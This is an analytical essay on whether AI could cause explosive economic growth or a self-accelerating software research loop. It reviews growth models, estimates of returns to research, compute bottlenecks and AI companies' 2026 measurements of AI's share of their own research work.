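Reinforcement learning, in which a system practises tasks and receives a reward for success, could plausibly have caused a single change of pace. Companies began to spend much more on it around 2024, and METR's first report suggested that this kind of training might give a one-time boost. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January 2026 figures, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of computing spending. A company can multiply a small share of its budget quickly, but the share can't exceed the whole budget. The readings of about four months are consistent with a slowdown, though they cover different periods and one uses the 80% horizon.

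The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. This measure also suggests that progress sped up once and has kept roughly the same pace for the past two years. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025, Epoch AI reports that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI puts the rise since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The best score went from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year.

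The AI Futures Project would not regard this as a refutation. It expects Epoch's index to rise in a straight line as effective compute grows exponentially, and only the horizon to bend upwards, because of how METR defines it. These expectations are consistent, since equal gains in general ability could produce larger and larger gains in the length of task a system can finish. But if AI were already making AI development accelerate strongly, the index should also be bending upwards, and it was not doing so through September 2026.

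## Economic models in which machines replace people

Some economists and forecasters think artificial intelligence could restore the feedback loop that the demographic transition broke. Higher output would pay for more machines, the machines would do people's work, including research, and the new ideas would raise output further. Earlier machines could do only part of this. A tractor can do the work of farmhands in the field, but it can't invent anything, as one of them might have.

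Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, puts the argument in terms of "accumulable" inputs, which become more plentiful as output rises. Labour, capital and technology were all accumulable until the demographic transition, when labour stopped being so. If AI systems can do people's jobs, labour becomes accumulable again. Davidson asks whether this could cause "explosive growth", defined as gross world product growing more than 30% a year. A rate of 30% is six times that of the 1960s, the fastest decade in Roodman's data.

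No existing trend points to such growth. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that published Davidson's work, notes that income per person in the richest economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on the mechanism.

### Increasing returns

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, reduce the argument to two equations. In the notation used for Kremer's model, with research spending R in place of people, they are

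Y = A · K^β

growth rate of A = g · R^ψ / A^(1−φ)

K is capital, which now includes the machines that do people's jobs. The exponent β describes how output responds to more capital. If machines do everything, β should be close to 1, because a second copy of every factory and its machines would double output. Because ideas are nonrival, any improvement in A would raise output beyond that doubling.

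The size of this extra gain depends on how hard ideas are to find. Bloom and colleagues' estimates for the United States imply that doubling research spending eventually raises productivity by 0.32 of a doubling, or about 25%. If output doubles and society keeps investing the same share of it, capital and research spending eventually double too. Output then rises by β + 0.32 doublings. The loop accelerates growth if this sum is above 1, which means β must be above 0.68.

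At present, people do most of the work, and their number does not respond to output. Capital earned about 35% of income in American private business between 1950 and 2023, which suggests a β of about 0.35. At that value, doubling capital and research spending raises output by only 59%, so the feedback loop dies out. If β were 1, the same doubling would multiply output by 2.5.

If research has no duplicated effort (ψ = 1), solving the two equations gives a scale exponent of

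B = (β + 0.32 − 1) / (β + 0.32)

With β at 1, B is 0.24, so each doubling of output takes about 15% less time than the last. This growth is hyperbolic, but starting from 3% a year, output would take about 140 years to reach infinity, so increasing returns can make growth accelerate without making it explosive soon.

### Cheap copies of workers

Something else has to supply a fast start. Erdil and Besiroglu's candidate is the falling cost of machine workers, and here they leave technological progress out altogether. Output depends on capital and on workers, some of them human and some of them AI systems that the economy can build. They find that output grows by more than 30% a year if the cost of one AI worker, in dollars, is below

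150,000 · s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that society invests. They estimated the cost at $15,000, by combining 2023 hardware prices with a guess that the brain performs 10^15 calculations per second. An investment share of 20% is then just enough.

If the brain performs 10^16 calculations per second, which is also a reasonable guess, each worker costs ten times as much, and the same model gives growth of about 6%. The estimate also leaves out robot bodies and assumes software will be as efficient as the brain. Cheaper hardware would raise the growth rate. In the favourable case, growth of 30% a year would transform the world economy, but it would still be only exponential.

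### Weak links

Partial automation may not be enough, even though β has to reach only 0.68. In the equation Y = A · K^β, plenty of one input can always make up for a shortage of another, but many tasks don't work like this. For example, a hospital with unlimited free diagnoses still needs someone to move the patients.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential. At σ = 0.5, an economy with two equally important tasks behaves like a journey with two legs of equal length. Making the first leg instantaneous doubles the average speed and can do no more than that, because the second leg takes as long as before. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the slow tasks "weak links". If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that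 account for a share q of the economy, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1/(1−q))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2% of American output, so if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3 and take cognitive work to be a third of the economy. With those values, automating all cognitive work would raise output by about 19% (their paper gives 18%).

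Erdil and Besiroglu use much the same model and get a much larger gain. They find that output rises a hundredfold if people keep 10% of tasks and σ is 0.5. Part of the difference comes from their higher σ and larger automated share, but they also let everyone who used to do the automated tasks move to the remaining ones, which multiplies the gain by a further 1/(1−q). The table gives output as a multiple of its previous level under each assumption.

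| Share of the economy automated | σ = 0.3, workers stay | σ = 0.3, workers move | σ = 0.5, workers stay | σ = 0.5, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| One third | 1.19 | 1.78 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 27 | 10 | 100 |

The truth is probably between the two assumptions, since an accountant can retrain as an electrician but will not be a good one immediately. Even the smallest figure in the last row would be an enormous change if it happened within a decade, since it would mean growth of about 10% a year. Weak links are therefore a strong argument against large gains from automating software or office work, but a weaker one against large gains from automating nearly everything.

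The evidence on σ favours Jones and Tonetti. Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are below 1. Jones and Tonetti argue that σ for individual tasks should be lower still, because the usual estimates include firms switching tasks from people to machines. They also note that computers' share of American business income has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, despite the huge increase in computing power. We would expect this if cheap computing could not easily replace other inputs.

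### The last tasks

Long-run output depends on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks. Let f be the share of tasks that people still do. When σ is 0.5 and machines are abundant, output is roughly proportional to 1/f².

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, considers an economy that automates a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. If that fraction is 1%, and f is the share of tasks not yet automated, f² falls by about 2% a year and output grows by about 2% a year. Machines do 90% of tasks after about 230 years and 99% after about 460, but growth never speeds up. In the paper's example, capital's share of income levels off at around a third because the goods that machines make become so cheap. William Baumol described the same effect in the 1960s, in which industries whose productivity improves quickly tend to shrink as a share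 of the economy and the slow ones come to dominate it.

Erdil and Besiroglu instead imagine automating 1% of the *original* tasks each year. By the formula, output grows by 2% in the first year, 4% in the fifty-first and 23% in the ninety-first, and it becomes infinite in the hundredth, when the last task is automated. This curve is a hyperbola with a B of 0.5, close to the 0.55 that Roodman estimated from history. But the model contains no feedback loop, because automation proceeds at a fixed pace. Growth accelerates because automating each task raises output by a larger percentage than automating the one before.

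Both economies have the same weak links and differ only in whether the last tasks are much harder to automate than the first. Nobody has good evidence about that. Erdil and Besiroglu find it difficult to imagine full automation without explosive growth. That seems right if full automation arrives at a definite date, but in the model of Aghion and colleagues the economy keeps getting closer to full automation without ever reaching it.

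### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

Jones and Tonetti add the research loop to a model of this kind. Ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. In one run of the model, machines improve about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in American private business since 1950. In the other, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where the difference is 9.5 points a year.

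With the first set, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. With the second set, growth is about 6% in 2030 and nearly 10% in 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

They also consider three long-run cases, in which machines eventually do all tasks, never do 3% of them, or get ever closer to doing them all. In the private-business version, growth eventually explodes in the first case and falls to a low rate in the second, but the paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

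The simulations are less solid than the historical accounting suggests. To estimate how quickly tasks had been automated, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each industry and when machines took them over. They call this measurement "heroic", and whether growth explodes in their middle case depends on it. By their approximate formula, growth explodes if machines take over more than about 1.75% of the remaining tasks each year, and their estimate for private business is 1.7%. If the true rate were half that, the 3.6-point advantage of machines, which they treat as a minimum, could be as small as 0.1 percentage points.

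Other critics think the simulations are too slow. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth to reach at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario, arguing that automation will happen sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume. Evidence from past machines may not resolve this disagreement about the pace of AI. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces most of the gap between economists and AI optimists to how seriously they take weak links.

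An earlier post by Coey (2025) argues instead that total output is the wrong measure. AI could transform large industries and raise living standards considerably even if slow industries hold down the growth rate. This is a good reason not to equate slow growth with a small effect, but in giving it Coey concedes the objection to explosive growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise expects large gains only after machines take over the vast majority of weak links.

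### Regulation, land, energy and investment

Even an economy without human workers would need land, energy and time to build things. Erdil and Besiroglu ask whether these limits would take effect before growth reached 30% a year. Towns and cities cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, which leaves room for a 67-fold expansion. On their figures, the Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from sunlight as people use. At 30% a year, output would grow 67-fold in 16 years and a thousandfold in 26. Without gains in efficiency, land and energy would therefore allow a couple of decades of explosive growth, but would stop output from growing towards infinity.

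These ceilings show how far output could rise, which is easier to estimate than how quickly anyone could build the power stations. Erdil and Besiroglu base their estimate of speed on China, whose economy sustained growth of about 10% a year and briefly reached 15%. They think twice that peak is plausible if AI helps with the building. But China was adopting technology and factory designs that already existed elsewhere, and a world economy growing explosively would have no more advanced economy to copy.

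They also try a cruder calculation. After farming began, growth sped up about thirtyfold before slow population growth became a bottleneck. Assuming one bottleneck per thirtyfold acceleration, they get a 40% chance of meeting another before growth speeds up tenfold, though a single past bottleneck is little evidence either way. They think the true figure is much lower, because labour and capital together seem to have a β well above 0.68.

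Governments could also slow growth by restricting the training of large AI systems, or by requiring people to supervise them in courts and hospitals, which would create a weak link by law. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that restrictions would last, because a country that dropped them would gain so much. They cite Britain's attempt to keep its industrial machinery and skilled workers from going abroad, which smugglers defeated between the 1780s and the 1840s. But Britain was trying to stop other countries from using machines, which is harder than restricting their use at home.

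They think each of these limits is unlikely to prevent explosive growth on its own, and give about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They report that Davidson gave explosive growth a 30% chance, conditional on sufficiently advanced AI.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that such a process had already begun, focusing on information technology. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes a typical simulation with a constant number of workers, capital that becomes 10% more productive every year, and an elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital of 1.25.

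Because that elasticity is above 1, people spend a growing share of their income on information capital as it gets cheaper. Eventually capital produces nearly everything. Output is then proportional to the amount of capital times its productivity, so the growth rate itself rises by about 10% a year, doubling every seven years, even though innovation does not accelerate. Output follows a double exponential, so Nordhaus's "singularity" means a sharp and lasting acceleration in growth.

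If the economy were on this path, productivity growth should be speeding up and capital's share of income should be rising towards 100%. Nordhaus listed six such signs and found four moving in the wrong direction. A forum summary of the tests, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, reports that productivity growth was slowing and that Nordhaus concluded the singularity would not come before 2100.

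In Jones and Tonetti's data, capital's share of American business income rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, which is the direction the model requires. At that pace it would take about another 150 years to reach 100%, and higher profit margins could explain some of the rise. The falling share of income earned by computers is stronger evidence against the model, because it suggests an elasticity below 1, and the mechanism works only if the elasticity is above 1. However, the figures for computers are too old to include most of the recent investment in AI data centres. The data also show no sign of capital becoming 10% more productive each year. By the usual measure, its productivity fell by 1% a year between 1950 and 2023, while overall productivity grew by 1.2% a year.

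That fall is hard to interpret because rapid automation can also lower the measured productivity of capital. When machines take over new tasks, a given amount of capital has to cover more of them, which reduces its measured productivity if σ is below 1. Rapid automation can therefore look like failure by Nordhaus's criteria. In the middle case of Jones and Tonetti's computer-industry simulation, growth explodes while capital's share stays near 37%, so a stable capital share would not rule out an explosion either. The share of tasks that people still do would be a more direct measure, but the estimates of it come from ChatGPT.

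## The condition for AI research to accelerate itself

Automating most of the economy would take a long time, but AI research is a small industry, and the systems it produces can join its own workforce. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which can then look for still better algorithms. This loop doesn't require new factories or human population growth. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether progress could keep accelerating this way with a fixed stock of chips.

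### The software loop

Let S be software efficiency, meaning how much research AI systems can do on a given stock of chips, and let R be research effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

growth rate of S = θ · R^λ · S^(−β)

This is the general research equation from Kremer's model, with θ for g, λ for ψ and β for 1 − φ. As before, λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and a higher β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. (The last section used β for something else, the response of output to capital.)

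If AI systems do all the research and the number of chips is fixed, R rises in proportion to S. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(λ−β), so the scale exponent B is λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, which is the same as r = λ/β being above 1. This ratio, the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input.

If β = 1, each doubling of efficiency takes about 13% less time than the last when λ is 1.2, and about 15% more when λ is 0.8. All three cases in the table start with a doubling time of six months.

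| Doubling time in months | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 5th | 3.4 | 6.0 | 10.4 |
| 10th | 1.7 | 6.0 | 20.9 |
| Infinite after | 46 months | never | never |

The value of r determines whether growth accelerates, but not how quickly. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), a model of AI and the economy, sets λ at 0.4 and β at 0.32. That gives a higher r of 1.25, but B is only 0.08, so each doubling is about 5% shorter than the last. If the first doubling took six months, efficiency would take more than nine years to become infinite, instead of just under four.

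Eth and Davidson illustrate the condition with an AI system that writes one research paper a month. The first two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can run two such systems. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each takes only 1.5 times as many papers, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if the workforce grows faster than the work required for the next doubling.

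Progress could be fast for a while even if it later slows down. Eth and Davidson estimate that the chips needed to train a leading system could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. They guess that so many copies doing research might cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two. If it fell to one month and r were 0.7, the first five doublings would take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Efficiency would rise about thirtyfold in ten months, even though each doubling would take longer than the last.

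### A higher threshold than Kremer's

Kremer's population loop accelerates if r is above land's share of output, about a third, while the software loop accelerates only if r is above 1. The thresholds differ because the workforce grows by different amounts when technology improves. In Kremer's model, doubling technology supports eight times as many people, whereas doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run only twice as many AI researchers.

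Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb provided the best-known evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. Their estimates for the whole American economy imply an r of about 0.32, just under Kremer's threshold and far below the estimate for software. But r varies widely between fields. They found that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Over the same period, the number of components on a chip doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so r for chips was about 5.

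Chips nevertheless improved roughly exponentially, because people did most of the research and their number did not rise in proportion to the chips' power. A high r makes growth explosive only if better technology also supplies the researchers, as it would if AI research were automated.

### Estimates of the returns to software research

Researchers can estimate r before AI does any research. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, then R^λ · S^(−β) has stayed constant, so λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of S. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort therefore gives r.

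Epoch AI, which introduces its work on this question in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, compared the fall in computing power needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition with the growth in the number of researchers in the field. The table includes the resulting estimate, as Eth and Davidson report it, and others that Tadepalli (2026) compares in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Davidson and Houlden's estimate comes from a 2025 analysis of how large a software explosion might be.

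| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

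Five of the six ranges include 1. The exception is Ho and Whitfill's (2025) range for language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, but they warn that the data on both research effort and its results are very imperfect. Three of the estimates concern image recognition, so they are probably not independent. Epoch AI's central estimates for less closely related fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

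These ranges include very different outcomes. If researchers never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1), each doubling of efficiency takes almost three times as long as the last at the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range, and about 60% as long at the top.

Much of the uncertainty comes from measuring efficiency. Tadepalli combines four measures and divides the result by the growth of staff at AI companies, which has been about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. The last column shows the value of r calculated from each measure alone.

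| Measure of efficiency | Yearly improvement | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running a language model, excluding cheaper hardware | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Computing power needed to train a language model | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Computing power needed for image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Language-model gains that do not depend on scale | 1.09-fold | 0.10 |

The estimate for the cost of running a model is the most relevant of the four, because that cost determines how many AI researchers a stock of chips can run. But the estimate relies on a few openly available models from April 2024 to November 2025. The other three estimates begin in 2012, so dividing them by recent staff growth compares different periods.

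In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) count both computing power and staff as research effort. They take efficiency and effort to be tripling each year, which makes r exactly 1. They also list estimates of efficiency growth from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year, which would put r anywhere from 0.4 to 2.1. So r seems to be somewhere near 1, but nobody knows whether it is above or below 1.

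Eth and Davidson think it is probably above 1, partly because efficiency figures leave out new abilities. A system that can do something its predecessors could not may be worth more than a more efficient version of an old one. They count a new ability as a doubling if it adds as much research output as doubling the number of copies would.

This definition is sensible but hard to apply. Tadepalli objects that the standard model assumes enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. This would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models. If this assumption is wrong, new abilities may matter more than the efficiency figures suggest, and extra copies may matter less.

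### While people still do part of the research

The condition r > 1 assumes that AI does all the research. Tadepalli's model divides research into many tasks, all essential, some of which only people can do. Research then accelerates only if efficiency improves fast enough and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks fast enough. People become the bottleneck if only efficiency improves. If AI takes over more tasks without efficiency improving, the same chips have to cover more work and the supply of AI labour does not grow.

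Tadepalli expresses both requirements as returns that must exceed 1, and estimates them at 1.07 for efficiency (range 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for the shrinking human share (range 0.60 to 8.22). Both ranges again include 1. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the simulations draw from ranges chosen to span the published evidence.

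The second estimate looks too high. It is based on METR's time horizons and the lengths of METR's own test tasks, which together imply that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still have to do. At the horizon's recent pace, the human share of research would fall by about 92% a year, which is hard to believe of companies that were more than doubling their staff. METR also chose its tasks to test AI systems, not to represent a researcher's working year. But even if each doubling automated only 30% of the remaining work, the bottom of Tadepalli's range, the return would be about 1.4 with the other inputs unchanged, which would still meet the condition.

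Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of counting tasks. Each extra point on the index takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency, which takes about 15% more research effort if r is 1. A one-point improvement therefore offsets the extra effort needed for the next one only if it makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

As a check, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was uncertain. A model 16 points higher would have had to raise productivity about tenfold to meet the threshold. Staff at Anthropic later reported a fourfold gain, or 9% a point, which Cunningham and colleagues consider an overestimate. This suggests that the loop was too weak over the period as a whole, but it could have strengthened towards the end. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and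 doubled again over the last four, the latest gains would have been 19% a point, enough to meet the threshold.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test ideas by training models, so they need chips as well as time to think. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and the rest to the final training of released models. If better software increases the number of researchers but the number of chips stays the same, each researcher may be able to run fewer experiments.

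How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between research labour and computing power. If σ is below 1, experiments cap research effort no matter how many researchers there are. For example, by the weak-link formula from the last section, if σ is 0.5 and labour accounts for a third of research costs, an infinite supply of researchers would raise research effort by only 50%. As software improved further, the effect of β would dominate and growth would slow, regardless of r.

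Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimates of σ for leading AI companies, using changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power. In their baseline model, labour and computing power are strong substitutes, which would let the software loop continue. When they assumed that experiments must grow along with the largest models, σ was about zero, which would make extra researchers useless without extra computing power. Their data on wages and research computing were poor, and the opposite results show how much the estimate depends on what counts as an experiment.

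In the middle case, where σ is exactly 1, labour's contribution to research equals its share of the cost, which one estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues puts at about a third. Doubling the number of AI researchers then raises research effort by only a third of a doubling, so r has to exceed 3. None of the central estimates in the table is that high.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If that compute falls as fast as software efficiency rises, the same chips can run twice as many experiments each time efficiency doubles. Researchers and experiments then grow together, and the threshold for r returns to 1 even if σ is zero. This is a good reply if small experiments show what will work in large models. If only full-size runs can show that, better software doesn't help, because a full-size run takes the same chips for the same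 time as before. So the disagreement is largely about how well small experiments predict large ones, which AI companies could test and may already know.

Companies can also buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, and they model a second loop in which more capable systems earn more money to pay for more computing. This would ease the shortage of experiments, but the speed of the loop would then depend on how quickly chip production and power supply can grow.

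Better evidence on σ could be inexpensive to collect. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. A company could also randomly assign teams different numbers of researchers and amounts of computing power.

### Training time and ceilings

Training a new system can take months. Ord's argument about delays implies that a feedback loop with a fixed minimum time per cycle cannot reach infinity in finite time. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also shorten training.

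But a developer who uses an efficiency gain to finish training sooner cannot also use it to train a more capable system. Suppose efficiency doubles twice between generations, and the developer uses one of those doublings to halve the training time. If the first run takes three months, all the later runs together take only another three. But each generation gets twice the effective training of the last, instead of four times. Training time would therefore weaken the loop without necessarily stopping it. Some improvements, such as better prompts and software that lets a model use tools, avoid this delay.

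The value of r may also change over time. Eth and Davidson accept that physical limits would eventually lower it, but they think software might improve enormously first. No one knows how far away those limits are.

Individual parts of the system can reach a limit much sooner. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a program already using half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, which could produce a burst of progress that stops when it reaches the parts AI cannot improve. An r estimated from human researchers' past work would not show this pattern, because it averages over every kind of improvement they found.

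### Gains that depend on scale

The row with an r of 0.10 in the table of efficiency measures comes from experiments in which Gundlach and colleagues retrained old types of language model with and without later innovations. They accounted for an efficiency gain of about 6,900-fold between 2012 and 2023. According to Tadepalli's summary, changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run contributed a factor of 2,700 to this gain, and changes whose benefit doesn't depend on scale contributed a factor of only about 2.6.

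This complicates the argument for the software loop, which assumes algorithms can keep improving while the chips stay fixed. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which a better algorithm helps only if there is enough computing power to exploit it. Once the algorithms make full use of the available chips, further discoveries have no effect until more chips are added. In that case, the historical record would still show rapid algorithmic progress, because computing power was growing throughout.

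They reply that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scales because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed supply, researchers would look for different improvements, as academic laboratories with small budgets already do to some extent. This is plausible, and the 2.6-fold figure is probably too pessimistic for a company that already has a very large stock of chips, since it may not have exhausted the algorithms that work at its present scale. But the reply also weakens the case for an explosion, because it means the past rate of progress is a poor guide to what researchers would achieve on fixed chips. Cunningham and colleagues call for measurements of efficiency at several scales, which would show how much of the past gain a company could have achieved without buying more computing power.

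## Measurements of AI-driven AI research to late 2026

AI can speed up its own development only if it does a real part of the research, its help makes researchers faster, and faster research produces better AI sooner. AI companies publish much more about the first condition than about the other two, and most of the figures come from their own records.

### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This is the share of lines entering production that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more, including scripts and experimental code. But writing code is only one part of research, and the share of lines doesn't show who decided what the code should do.

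In September Anthropic introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic used its own models to grade the work from Slack messages and other internal records.

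The index can rise quickly after a modest improvement in the model. A task counts as "led" only once it moves from AL3 to AL4, so many tasks just below that threshold can cross it together. Almost two-thirds of Anthropic's work was still at AL3 in August, so the index could jump again in the same way.

OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it has an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work, where an agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps. Before June, the agents had run for less total time than people worked.

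Agent time is an input, however, and an agent can spend hours on useless work. Over six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. High-level planning was still a very small fraction of the agents' output.

Cunningham and colleagues cite another OpenAI figure, that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. The increase is so large partly because the share started low, at what must have been 1% or less.

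### Carrying out research and choosing it

Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. The faster code must still pass the same checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic cautions that the result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so it doesn't imply that real training runs would become 52 times as fast.

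Claude agents also worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured the gap between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But their solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. As in the speed test, the agents had a fixed score to improve.

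Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement. It took 129 moments in real working sessions when a researcher had gone off course, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It preferred the suggestions of the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview 64% of the time. The selection favours the models, because the researcher had chosen badly every time. On 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The rise from one model to the next is therefore more informative than the 64%.

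In a less encouraging outside test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a success rate, but they fit the companies' own accounts, in which AI is much better at carrying out research than at deciding what research is worth doing. This gap matters because, in Tadepalli's model, the tasks that only people can do eventually limit the overall speed.

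### How much faster researchers work

The best-designed measurement, and one of the oldest, is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Becker and colleagues at METR let 16 programmers use AI on a random selection of their 246 tasks. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI systems have improved so much since then that the slowdown is a poor guide to how AI affects productivity now. The programmers' mistaken belief is harder to dismiss, because most newer figures are also people's estimates of their own productivity.

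Those estimates are high and rising. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research staff was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would with no AI. Technical workers in a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold. By October, some Anthropic employees were reporting as much as twelvefold in informal polls, according to the Argentine news report *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* in Diario Popular.

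Anthropic thinks the true gain in March was probably somewhat less than fourfold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an assessment of an Anthropic risk report, also notes that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

Counting output avoids relying on people's beliefs, but it can overstate how much AI helps. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

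When engineers code faster, their finished work inevitably increases by less than their code output, because the rest of their job limits how much they can complete. At Anthropic, engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it.

AI can also remove bottlenecks. Several OpenAI teams have held office hours to help researchers fix failed experiments. Attendance has declined this year, and one team has stopped holding them. OpenAI also reports that its researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since its records began in January 2025. But its computing power had grown significantly too, so the number of experiments doesn't isolate the effect of AI.

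Another complication is that people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one kind of software error at Anthropic, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes are useful, but they did not save Anthropic four years of work, because nobody would have spent four years on them.

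### Why the trend need not change

Between February and August, Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading a quarter of it. Over the same months, the best score on Epoch's index kept rising at about the pace of the previous two years, which is compatible with Claude's larger role.

If the work that Claude leads used to take 26% of researchers' time and now takes none, researchers would get through 1.35 times as much work. But they also need computing power for experiments. If labour contributes a third of research effort, as in the middle case of the last section, effort would rise by only 11%.

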